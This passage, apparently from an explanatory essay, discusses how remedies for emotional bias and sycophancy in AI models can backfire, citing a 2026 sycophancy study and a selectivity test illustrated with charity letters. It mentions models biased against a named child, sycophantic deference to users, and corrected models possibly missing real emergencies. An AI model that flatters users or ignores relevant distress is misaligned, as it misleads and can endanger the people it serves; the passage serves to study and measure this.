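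A remedy that corrects one model can therefore distort another. In Raiyan's first experiment, several models gave less to the named child even before any correction. Instructing such a model to discount personal stories could worsen this bias, so an organisation should measure its own model's bias before choosing a remedy.

A remedy can also make a model ignore distress that matters. If a patient writes in terror about pain spreading down one arm, a model that had learned to discount frightened messages might miss the pain, which is relevant even if the terror may not be. Training on cold replies avoided the extra factual errors that warmth training caused, but accuracy on trivia can't show whether a model would recognise an emergency. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models that learn to resist users can become worse at changing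 their minds for good reasons.

Tests that include only irrelevant emotion can't detect this kind of harm. Gupta and colleagues applied a stricter standard to some of their models, calling training selective only if it reduced the influence of wrong hints by at least 5 percentage points and that of correct hints by no more than half as much. A charity could apply the same standard with two sets of letters, one adding only emotional language and the other also revealing a serious symptom.

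Suppose that emotional language alone raises an applicant's chance of getting help by 12 points, and that revealing the symptom raises it by 20. A remedy that lowers these effects to 2 and 17 points passes, because it removes 10 points of unwanted influence and only 3 of the influence worth keeping. If it lowered them to 2 and 8 instead, it would fail because it would remove 12 points of the influence worth keeping, but a test of emotional language alone would not detect this loss.
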